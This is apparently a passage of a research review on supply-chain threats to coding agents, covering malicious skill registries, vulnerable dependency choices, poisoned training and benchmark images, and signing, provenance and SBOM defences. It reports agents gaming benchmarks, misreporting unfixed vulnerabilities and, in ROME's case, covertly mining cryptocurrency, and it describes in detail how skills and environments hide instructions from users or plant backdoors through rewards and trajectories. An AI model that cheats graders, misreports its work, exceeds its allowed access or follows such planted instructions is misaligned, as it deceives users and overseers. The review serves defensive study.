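*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a still broader measure, which counts an attack as successful if the agent merely says it will run the command. The choice of measure can change the reported success rate several-fold. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Qu and colleagues report a rate of 13.5% if writing the harmful code is enough and 2.3% if the code has to execute, based on the same 1,070 runs.

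## Observations of what agents fetch and choose

The experiments measured how agents respond to attacks that researchers planted, so they can't show what real attackers publish or which packages agents pick in ordinary work. Registries of agent skills provide evidence of what attackers publish, and the code changes that agents propose to open-source projects show some of the packages that agents pick.

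### Two collections of malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, examined 98,380 skills that two websites listed in January 2026. The websites index skills from public GitHub projects without vetting them. The researchers narrowed the list in three steps:

1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects credentials, and used a model to check the written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
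2. They ran each candidate in a container with fake keys, for up to 60 seconds, and recorded its files and network traffic. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. The websites have since removed all 157.

The confirmed skills make up 0.16% of the total, which is a minimum because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also rechecked a tenth of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the unconfirmed candidates would include about 78 more malicious skills, raising the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. A dormant trigger isn't necessarily malicious, but if the same proportion of all the unconfirmed candidates had dormant triggers and all of those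 were malicious, the share would be about 4%.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) started from known attacks on ClawHub, the public skill registry for OpenClaw. They took names and accounts from security reports, then searched for other skills by the same accounts and on similar topics. They recovered deleted skills from Git history and checked that they had the version described in the original report. Two researchers read each skill's code and text before including it.

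The search found 703 malicious skills, of which 607 (86.3%) had instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so the 86.3% mostly reflects the habits of a few attackers. These figures also don't measure how common malicious skills are on ClawHub, because the researchers searched specifically for them.

### Why these figures don't give a chance of infection

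Other searches have produced very different shares. *ASTELD* (2026) reports counts by the security companies Koi Security and Bitdefender from a large attack on ClawHub in early 2026. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned three marketplaces, mainly for harmful instructions. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned skills of medium popularity from two marketplaces.

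| Search | Skills examined | Share counted as malicious | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 12% | Company audit |
| Bitdefender | Over 10,700 | About 8% | Company scan |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | About 5% | Automated verdict of suspicious or malicious |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | At least 0.16% | Observed behaviour and human review |
| Etteib and colleagues | About 134,000 | At least 0.1% | Human review of 359 flagged skills |

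Automated verdicts are a weak basis for counting suspicious skills. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. In a small sample that people also reviewed, the scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look.

Even an accurate share of listings would not be the chance that an installation leads to harm. That depends on two other quantities:

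chance of harm per installation = share of installations that are of malicious skills × chance that the harmful part then runs

Neither collection measures either quantity. The first quantity depends on which skills people install, and the most popular tenth of ClawHub's listings accounts for 47% of its downloads. One popular malicious skill could therefore reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones.

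### What install counts add

The largest published install count comes from Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. In July 2026, an attacker copied the AI tool Paperclip, including its skills, under a look-alike name. The copied skills, still harmless, had begun to receive installs on the registry skills.sh by 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that steals credentials. The skills had more than 1.7 million installs when they were removed on 2 August, after Zenity reported them.

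The install total does not measure the number of victims. The registry counts installs rather than users, and the total combines several related skills, some with counts near 300,000, so someone who installed the whole set would be counted several times. Some installs also date from the six days before the skills became harmful. Agents were supposed to open the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, so many later installs may never have run the malware.

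The counts do show that a malicious skill can become prominent. On the day the attacker added the harmful guide, the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list. They stayed available for 22 more days. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that month, and outsiders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This is only one attacker, but the packages contained much the same malware as the skills, which suggests that monitoring was much weaker for skills.

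Counts from other registries have different problems. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install numbers out of part of their analysis because those numbers undercount installs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that attackers inflated ClawHub downloads and ratings to push malicious skills up the listings. A high download count may therefore be part of an attack, and neither people nor agents should treat it as a sign of safety.

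### Mostly familiar malware

Guo and colleagues conclude that most of the 703 skills they studied contain conventional malware. The typical fake prerequisite installs a program that could just as easily have come from a malicious package or an email. One calculator skill contains almost the same remote-control code as an older PyPI package, with a different server address.

Results from the antivirus service VirusTotal support this conclusion. It detected 87.9% of the 703 skills, but only 21.6% of those in the full benchmark, which adds thousands of generated skills to cover a wider range of attacks.

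Many of these attacks didn't need to fool an agent either. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* describes 386 ClawHub skills, disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools, that tricked users into running the malicious commands themselves. An agent can make the trick easier because a download looks like one more step in the agent's task.

Twelve of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself. One added a hook to Claude Code that would fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, much as Mini Shai-Hulud did. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to spread the attacker's instructions to other agents.

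Liu and colleagues found a larger share, with 16 of their 157 skills (10.2%) relying mainly on overriding the agent's instructions. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message and not to mention it to the user. A single publisher made 85 of the 157 skills, almost all of them credential stealers that ran downloaded code. Without that publisher's skills, the share that mainly override instructions would be about a fifth. That share therefore depends heavily on how many near-copies the busiest attacker uploads.

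This minority matters more for poisoned images than its size suggests, because malware scanners look for code rather than written instructions.

A harmless skill can also be risky if an attacker later changes it, as happened with the copied Paperclip skills. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills they examined could run shell commands and that 13% could access credentials. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but in at least one major agent this list removes approval prompts without restricting the skill. Most authors leave the list out, and 59% of those who include it understate what their skill can do.

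### Dependency choices in public code

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which its maintainers can accept or reject. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and humans. For every package that a request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public at the time.

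| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable version chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Patched version available, as a share of the vulnerable choices | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Major upgrade needed, as a share of the vulnerable choices | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

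The percentages of vulnerable choices leave out the remaining changes, which removed dependencies. Removing a vulnerable package does count as a fix, however.

Agents could have chosen a patched version in about 800 of the 924 cases. Their choices were also harder to fix. More than a third required a major upgrade, such as from version 1 to version 2, which often means changing the project's own code.

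Overall, agents made 98 more changes that introduced a vulnerable version than changes that fixed one, while humans made 1,316 more changes that fixed one than introduced one. A single package version can have several vulnerabilities. When each is counted separately, agents introduced 2,418 and fixed 1,439, a difference of 979.

### Is the comparison fair?

Singla and colleagues call the human requests only a "contextual baseline" because they don't know whether the two groups were doing the same work; the groups' work did differ in several ways.

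Someone whose task is to update a package is more likely to pick a patched version than someone adding a feature. Routine maintenance and build work made up 22.1% of human requests, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), and 4.5% of agent requests, according to figures in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that agents and humans are equally careful, and both choose a vulnerable version in 1% of maintenance changes and 3% of other changes. If maintenance accounts for 27% of agents' changes and 68% of humans', the overall rates are:

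agents: 0.27 × 1% + 0.73 × 3% = 2.46%

humans: 0.68 × 1% + 0.32 × 3% = 1.64%

These match the observed rates exactly, but they require a 41-percentage-point gap in the amount of maintenance. The gap between the requests is about 18 points, although a maintenance request may change many packages at once. Version updates also made up a larger share of agents' changes (25.5%) than of humans' (15.8%), which is evidence against this explanation. Differences in task probably explain some of the gap, but it's unclear how much.

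The human requests came from 818 projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The agents' requests came from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). More popular projects may have stricter rules on dependencies, which would lower the human rate.

The human requests run from January to 22 June 2025 and the agents' from December 2024 to 30 July 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex made 21,799 of the agents' requests. Codex was only released in mid-May 2025, so most of the agents' requests are from the later part of the period, when researchers had published more vulnerabilities in the same old versions. This would raise the agents' rate somewhat.

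The human group includes every pull request not identified as coming from a coding agent, so some may come from agents that left no visible mark, or from Dependabot and other programs that update packages automatically. A developer may also have chosen the version in a request counted as an agent's.

The number of independent choices is also uncertain. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests from the same dataset added a new dependency. Singla and colleagues counted roughly 24,000 additions by agents. If only 1.3% of their agent pull requests contained these additions, each would have added about 55 packages on average. That is implausibly high, so the two studies probably define an addition differently. Still, a few very large pull requests could account for many of the 924 vulnerable choices.

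The study therefore doesn't show that agents choose worse versions than people do on the same task. The finding that agents usually had a patched version available is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the comparison with people.

### Newer agents

The pull requests are old by the standards of coding agents, and only 459 of them came from Claude Code. The evidence on current agents comes from controlled tests. In one of these, by Sharma and colleagues, most of the outdated versions were of GitHub Actions.

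Agents still have difficulty repairing vulnerable dependencies. *VulnBump* (2026) tested whether they could do so in real projects without breaking the build or the tests. Claude Code failed 124 times without help and 69 times when given the results of a security scan. In 70 of the 124 failures, it reported fixing vulnerabilities that a new scan still found. A maintainer who relies on the agent's report could therefore accept a change that leaves the project vulnerable.

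### Where observation and experiments disagree

The laboratory rates of vulnerable choices are far higher than 2.46%. But Bagmar and Saraf wrote the vulnerable versions into the project's files, and Wang and colleagues tested models that were answering from memory. Wang and colleagues also counted tasks, which could involve several packages, whereas Singla and colleagues counted each package separately. The laboratory results show what happens when an agent encounters a vulnerable version or can't look up a better one, and the pull requests suggest this is fairly uncommon in everyday work.

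For skills, the attacks tested in the laboratory differ in method from those found in use. Researchers have mostly tested subtle attacks, such as harmful code in an example, because current agents often refuse obvious ones. Most of the malicious skills found on ClawHub are cruder. Attackers may not need anything subtler while users run the commands themselves and many agents have weak protections. The laboratory attacks are a better guide to what a careful attacker could do, and that attacker's skills are also less likely to appear in collections of known malicious skills.

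Pull requests don't record everything agents fetch. An agent may install a package, find that it doesn't help and leave it out of the final change. The pull request then contains no trace of the package, even though the package's code may already have run in the agent's container.

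## Third-party environments in training and evaluation

Deleting a poisoned container stops any malware inside it but doesn't undo the damage to a model trained there, because training has already changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Every copy of the model has that change, including copies that never run in the poisoned image. If the container was used in a test, a wrong score may already be in a published comparison. Isolating the container does little against either problem, because rewards, recordings and scores are supposed to leave it.

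### The same images train several models

Training a coding agent can take thousands of environments, each with a real project, a bug and tests that check the fix. These are slow to build, so developers reuse other people's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, list the images they used for an open coding model from the company Moonshot AI:

| Collection | Images | Who built the images |
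|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,356 | The collection's publishers |
| R2E-Gym-Lite | 3,671 | The collection's publishers |
| SWE-bench-extra | 3,846 | Kimi-Dev's developers |

Outsiders had therefore built 6,027 of the 9,873 images, or 61%. The other 3,846 also contain third-party code, because an automated process installed whatever packages each project listed. The process accepted an image if a test failed before the known fix was applied and passed afterward, which shows that the image works but not that it is safe.

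*SWE-Master* (2026) describes another coding agent whose training system uses SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and two other public collections. One bad image in SWE-Gym could therefore affect models from unrelated developers.

### How a bad environment changes the weights

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn higher rewards more likely. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, describe one round of a common method called GRPO:

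1. The environment supplies a task.
2. The model makes several attempts at it.
3. The environment gives each attempt a reward, r.
4. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, A, and adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a poisoned image contains an altered test program that passes only solutions that use the attacker's package. If one of four attempts uses the package, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. That attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model towards using the package, even if the other three solutions were correct.

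If none of the four attempts had used the package, all the rewards would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from them. An attacker who controls only rewards must therefore target a behavior the model already shows occasionally.

Observations, such as command output, affect the weights less directly than the model's own turns. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues explain in *Kerkoporta* (2026) that training normally teaches a model to reproduce only its own turns, with tool output serving as context. A malicious sentence in a README therefore affects the weights only if it changes what the model writes next. In reinforcement learning, the resulting attempt must also earn a good reward.

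Trajectories, the complete records of an agent's attempts at a task, can spread the harm from a poisoned image to other models. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model work in an environment, then train a smaller "student" model to imitate its successful trajectories. If the teacher obeys a planted instruction but still completes its task, the trajectory can pass the filter for success. The student then learns the harmful action as part of how to do the task well, and its developer may never have run the poisoned image.

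Kimi-Dev was exposed to third-party environments mainly through rewards and recorded trajectories. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote each fix without exploring the container, which only ran the tests and returned a reward of 0 or 1. The developers later trained the model on about 5,000 publicly available trajectories.

### Backdoors in small reinforcement-learning agents

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters a particular trigger. The most direct experiments on planting backdoors through a training environment used small agents that play video games or control robots. These agents are not language models and choose from a narrow range of actions.

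In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) supplied an opponent for an agent learning to play Atari games. The opponent had no access to the learner's rewards or weights and made only legal moves. In Boxing, it sometimes stood still for four steps as a trigger. If the learner then did the same, the opponent deliberately played badly, so the learner won points for freezing.

When about 3% of the training experience contained the trigger, the learner performed the planted action after 91.3% of triggers. The often-quoted "over 90%" comes from this result, which was the best of 12 combinations of game, training method and network. Success rates for the other 11 ranged from 31% to 87%. In one of these, further training against normal opponents reduced the rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

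Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, put the attack in the simulator itself, which is closer to a poisoned image. Their method, Daze, does not read or change the rewards. If the agent takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, the simulator continues as normal. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. Random actions nearly always earn less reward, so ordinary training teaches the agent to take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears.

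Daze succeeded 92% to 99% of the time in three simulated movement tasks with the trigger in 1% of steps, and at least 97% of the time in four Atari games with the trigger in 0.3% of steps. The agents performed about as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent. The backdoor also worked on real robots, including one that drove into another robot at an intersection.

A container could use the same trick by making commands fail until the agent does what the attacker wants. This would probably be harder with a language model. An Atari agent has at most 18 possible moves and will soon try the right one by accident, whereas a coding agent might never happen to type a particular web address.

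Retraining a model doesn't help if the fault is in the training software. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a component of the training system, and it survived full retraining of the model.

### Experiments on language-model agents

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a poisoned environment on language-model agents. They put an instruction in a tool's output or a web page, telling the teacher model to send private information to an outside server. They then trained a student model on recordings of the teacher and showed the student the same instruction.

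| | Customer-service tasks (τ-bench) | Web-browsing tasks (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Attack success rate before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success rate after training | 100% | 92% |

The poisoned training also raised the student's success rate on its real tasks, from 23% to 44% on τ-bench, so a developer who checked only performance would have seen an improvement.

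The trigger in this test was the full malicious instruction, so training mainly made the student more likely to follow an instruction it might have followed even before training. When the researchers added poisoned examples directly to the training data, less conspicuous triggers worked about as well. The teacher for the web tasks was Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. A current model would probably refuse more often, leaving fewer harmful actions for a student to copy.

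Filtering removed only some of the poisoned recordings. The best of four detectors caught 69% of the poisoned web recordings without any false alarms, but it would have left more than 370, and 225 poisoned examples had been enough for at least some attacks to succeed in an earlier test. On τ-bench, the most effective detector caught only 21% of the poisoned recordings and wrongly flagged half of the harmless ones.

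The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues found success rates above 90% even after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning cut the rate in coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and that subsequent reinforcement learning barely changed it. When the attacker had prepared the backdoor to survive later training, one model still had a rate of 76% at the end. A developer who discovers a bad training environment would therefore do better to return to weights saved before it was used than to train the existing model further.

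Clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that is already in a model. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) trained two models to have a very weak tendency to send questions to an attacker's server. The server returned correct answers, so using it earned higher rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the models' use of the server from at most 0.2% of cases to between 40% and 98% on training questions. The attacker never touched the tasks, rewards or training program, but the environment had to allow internet access. The amplification failed when the initial tendency was weaker.

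The same experiment shows how tool output can change a model's weights. The server's answers included a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer and an instruction to copy it. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, copied the recommendation, and training reinforced the copied text along with the correct answer. The model had mentioned the brand in 7% of its answers to new questions about printers, and this rose to 68%. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the rate of insecure code rose from 6% to 72%.

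Because of its safety training, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the advertisement as suspicious and refused to copy it, but it still learned to send questions to the server. A poisoned image might not need the server, because an altered tool inside the image could print both the answer and the advertisement, though Lai and colleagues did not test this.

Bad rewards alone can undo a model's safety training. Huang and colleagues used a commercial training service to train GPT-OSS-20B in an environment that rewarded harmful answers. Its harmfulness score on a standard set of dangerous requests rose from 0.25 to 79.20. The attacker was the service's customer and wanted a harmful model, whereas the victim of a poisoned image wouldn't know what the environment was rewarding. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes a more selective attack, in which a small amount of poisoned training data rewards harmful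 answers only when a trigger is present.

As a defence, Huang and colleagues propose mixing some openly harmful answers with the model's own and checking whether the environment gives the harmful ones higher rewards. Someone who downloads a coding environment could similarly submit solutions that they know are wrong. This would expose a test program that passes everything, but probably not one that favours a single package.

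### Scores from a container that the agent can change

Benchmarks have a similar weakness. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether agents can fix real bugs from GitHub projects. Its evaluator applies an agent's changes in a container, runs the tests there and relies on the output. The changes can affect how the tests run, so a pass doesn't prove that the agent fixed the bug.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often benchmarks have flaws that let an agent score highly without doing the tasks. Its system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to look for these flaws. It found 219 in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. In six of the ten, the main flaw was that the agent and the grader shared an environment, that the grader trusted output the agent could change, or both.

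The audit measured what an agent could do, so it doesn't show that nine benchmarks' published results are false. But some agents do cheat. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' commit history. The environment was vulnerable rather than poisoned, since nobody had put the history there to help agents cheat. If developers train a model in an environment with such a flaw, cheating earns rewards and the model learns to cheat more often.

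Repairs worked best where the original design was sound. Wang and colleagues had an agent fix the flaws, then ran BenchJack again. After three rounds, four benchmarks had fewer than 10% of their tasks still open to cheating, and two of those had none. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack found new ways to cheat after the first round of repairs because the agent being tested and the grader were still too closely connected.

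Grading in a fresh container removes any changes the agent made to the old one, but not changes that the image's publisher made. Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 images always report a pass. A model that truly solves 60% of the tasks, spread evenly, would then score:

(0.60 × 475 + 25) / 500 = 62%

A model that solves 40% would score 43%, so the weaker model would gain more. A safer grader would start from an image the evaluator built and compare the program's results with the correct answers outside the container. The evaluator would still have to run the agent's code somewhere and treat its output as untrusted.

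### No documented case of a poisoned training image

Six searches in early December 2026 (one of news, one of the wider web and four of research papers) found no documented case of someone deliberately poisoning a public training image. The nearest case was the March attack on the scanner Trivy, in which attackers put malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub (The Hacker News, 2026). Those images had no known connection with training.

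Six searches could easily have missed a case, and developers might not notice one either. Lai and colleagues cite ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. With no attacker involved, ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Monitoring during the training run did not detect this, and the developers learned of it from firewall alerts.

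Lai and colleagues had a model review a sample of training transcripts for signs of the backdoor. With the best prompt they found, it flagged 22 transcripts, only one of which contained a call to the attacker's server. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught more.

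## Signing, build provenance and SBOMs tested against the attacks

Software outside an image can check it before anything inside it runs, so text planted in the image cannot influence the result. The usual checks cover whether the content has changed, who signed it, which build produced it and what components it contains. As a running example, suppose a small company, Acme, publishes `acme/pytools`, a Python image for coding agents, and a customer wants to run its own agents in it.

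### Pinning by digest

Acme's build service produces the image and calculates its digest. Pinning that digest protects the customer from a changed image but, as Docker points out, doesn't prove who published the image.

A pin also covers only the image. If the customer's setup script then installs 40 Python packages, those packages need their own pins, usually in a lockfile that records a hash for each one.

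### Signing with Sigstore

Older signing schemes make the publisher look after private keys for years. With Docker Content Trust, for example, a publisher who loses the root key can't recover it, as Docker warns. Sigstore, an open-source project, instead uses an account that the publisher already has, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025). *ARGO-SLSA* (2025) describes Sigstore's main parts, which Acme would use like this:

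1. Acme's build service runs Cosign, the signing tool, which creates a temporary key pair.
2. The build service proves its identity with a token from GitHub. A person could log in with a GitHub or Google account instead.
3. Fulcio, the certificate service, issues a short-lived certificate that ties the temporary key to that identity.
4. Cosign signs the image's digest and stores the signature next to the image in the registry.
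5. Rekor, a public log that resists tampering, records the signature. Acme can search the log for signatures it didn't make.
6. The customer's software checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, then compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expects.

The last comparison is essential because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid certificate. Someone who publishes a look-alike image called `acmee/pytools` can sign it under their own name, and the signature will be valid.

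The customer also has to decide how much of the identity to compare. For an automated build, the certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the Git branch or tag, so a project that builds each release from a new tag has a slightly different identity every time. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that requiring the full identity to stay the same raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced this to 13.9%, but it would also let through a release built from an unreviewed branch.

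A valid signature shows that someone with the expected identity signed the content. The signer may not have read it, or an attacker may have taken over the signing workflow, as happened to TanStack. Even an honest publisher may sign an image that contains old libraries and mistakes.

### Build records with in-toto and SLSA

in-toto is a framework for signed records, or attestations, of the steps that produced a piece of software. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the three parts of such a record. The subject identifies the product, here the digest of Acme's image. The predicate type gives the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. SLSA, a supply-chain security standard, uses this structure for build provenance, so the predicate for Acme's image would name the source repository, the commit and the build workflow. A signed wrapper called DSSE holds the whole statement.

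The customer can then require a record showing that the image was built from Acme's repository by its usual workflow. An attacker who steals only Acme's registry password can upload an image but can't produce that record. A mismatch of this kind helped Docker detect the malicious KICS images.

A provenance record doesn't help if the malicious code was already in the commit, or if an attacker altered a tool that the build uses. The record can also be wrong without an attack. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes provenance that named the commit that started a release workflow, although the workflow then changed the source and built from a newer commit.

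Rebuilding the software from its source could expose a tampered build, because the result wouldn't match the published file. Solarin and colleagues tried this for 34,005 packages, using only public information and ignoring harmless differences in metadata. For packages without attestations, the results were:

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Match, as a share of completed rebuilds | Match, as a share of all attempts |
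|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The mismatches analysed had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. A customer who refused every package that couldn't be matched would lose almost three-quarters of these npm packages. On npm, a rebuild is therefore more useful for investigating one suspicious release than as a general requirement.

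### What an SBOM lists

Acme can also publish an SBOM, usually in the standard SPDX or CycloneDX format. A tool reads the image and writes an entry for each component. A CycloneDX entry might give the name `facenet-pytorch`, version 2.5.3, the MIT licence and a standard package identifier. When someone announces a flaw in a library, the customer can search its SBOMs for that library without unpacking any images.

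SPDX can list individual files as well as packages, so Acme's SBOM might include the instruction file `CLAUDE.md`. The entry would look much the same whether the file contained an instruction to run the tests before committing or one to send the user's keys to an attacker. A hash in the entry would differ between the two versions, but it wouldn't show which one was harmful.

An SBOM can also be wrong about ordinary software. On a Debian-based image, SBOM tools read the package manager's list, `/var/lib/dpkg/status`, which the image's author can edit. If an attacker replaces `git` with a malicious copy and leaves its entry unchanged, the SBOM will list the ordinary `git`. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, also reports attacks that exploit differences in how tools read package metadata. Tests of SBOM tools may miss these problems, because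 many tests count only the package manager's entries as components, according to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026).

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 55,444 SBOMs that six tools generated for 3,287 software projects. Average agreement between tools on which packages a project contained was only 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the programming language. The licence information was accurate less than 20% of the time. Newer versions of the tools, tested a year later, had the same basic problems.

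Tools do better at listing a container's operating-system packages, because the package manager already keeps a list. In *SBOMproof*, Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues (2025) built a test image listing 63,461 Debian packages, and three of the six toolsets they tried reported exactly that number. But the tools wrote package identifiers differently, so when one tool scanned an SBOM made by another, it often found no vulnerabilities, a problem the researchers call "SBOM confusion". A customer who receives an SBOM from Acme and gets an empty vulnerability report should therefore scan the image itself before trusting the result.

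Even scanning an image with matching tools gave very uneven results. On 20 popular Debian-based images, tools from Anchore, Google and Trivy found all 261 known vulnerabilities, while Docker's found 76%, Amazon's 24% and Microsoft's 4%. On the Alpine versions of these images, no toolset found more than 24%. The tools tested were versions from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed.

### VEX: which listed flaws matter

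A scan of Acme's image might list hundreds of flaws, most of which can't be exploited there. The publisher can use a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to tell users which ones matter. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) lists the statement's main fields as the product, the vulnerability and a status. The publisher can set the status to "not affected" and add a reason, for example that the program never calls the vulnerable code.

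The statement is only as trustworthy as its author, since the publisher of a poisoned image could mark every flaw as harmless. Even an honest author may assume that only the image's default program will run, but an agent with a shell can run other programs.

Writing these statements takes expert time. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the work. It used 75 cases, each pairing one of 35 real projects with a known flaw in one of its dependencies. Security experts had spent about 30 minutes on each case and judged that 22 projects were really affected. The agents received the source code and the flaw's CVE number and had to find everything else themselves.

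| System | Overall accuracy | Share of affected projects found | Share of "affected" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 89.3% | 72.7% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 88.4% | 87.9% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 84.0% | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Trivy | 38.7% | 59.1% | 26.0% |
| OSV-Scanner | 33.3% | 77.3% | 27.4% |

Always answering "not affected" would have been right 70.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but missed six of the 22 affected projects on average, while Opus missed fewer than three. Opus also raised about six false alarms, compared with two for GPT-5.5. For a customer deciding which warnings to ignore, Opus was the safer choice, because a missed flaw is usually worse than an unnecessary update.

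Either model costs about $0.60 to $1.08 per case, far less than half an hour of an expert's time. But the benchmark is small and has no JavaScript projects, and each project is judged mainly by its default settings. It also didn't include attempts to mislead the agents, although an agent that assesses a poisoned image has to read files that the attacker wrote.

### The check before the agent starts

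The customer now has everything it needs for a decision. A program on the host, outside the container, could work as follows:

1. It looks up the digest D that the tag `acme/pytools:3` currently points to.
2. It verifies the signature on D and checks that the signer is Acme.
3. It verifies the build record and checks that it names Acme's repository and workflow.
4. It scans the image or its SBOM for serious flaws and removes those that a trusted VEX statement dismisses.
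5. It starts the container from D rather than from the tag, which an attacker could have moved in the meantime.

The rule for starting the container is:

start D only if signer(D) ∈ P, source(D) ∈ R and F(D) − V(D) = ∅

Here P is the set of trusted signers, R is the set of trusted source repositories, F(D) is the set of serious flaws found in the image, and V(D) is the set of flaws that VEX statements dismiss. If any flaws remain after subtracting V(D) from F(D), the container doesn't start.

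For clusters that run many containers, Docker recommends two ready-made options that can do part of this. Kyverno can check Cosign signatures before a container starts, and Ratify with Gatekeeper works with Notation, another signing tool.

### Which attacks each check would stop

Each cell of the table gives the condition under which the check would stop the attack.

| Attack | Digest pin | Signature | Build provenance | SBOM scan, with VEX |
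|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | Someone checked the name before recording the digest | The check requires the intended publisher | The check requires the intended repository | Someone compares the listed names with the intended ones |
| Stolen publisher account | The digest predates the theft | The thief can't sign with the expected identity | The thief can't run the project's own build | A database already lists the malicious version |
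| Compromised build | The digest predates the compromise | Never, if the build does the signing | The record shows an unexpected source or workflow | The scan lists the added component and a database flags it |
| Moved tag | The digest belongs to a clean version | The attacker has no image with the publisher's signature | The new image lacks the expected record | A database already lists what the new image contains |
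| Outdated library | Never; the pin preserves the library | Never | Never | The SBOM is complete, the flaw is public and VEX doesn't wrongly dismiss it |
| Harmful text in an authentic file | The text is newer than the pinned version | Someone added the text after signing | Someone added the text outside the recorded build | Never; an entry doesn't judge the text |
| Changed agent kit | The approval applies to one digest | Someone other than the publisher made the change | The change came from outside the expected project | The list includes permissions, and a program compares them |

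Checking signatures doesn't always stop an attacker who can move a tag. The attacker could point the tag at an old version of Acme's image that has a serious flaw. Acme signed that version, so its signature is still valid. Pinning the image by digest would stop this attack, and a rule against moving to older versions might too.

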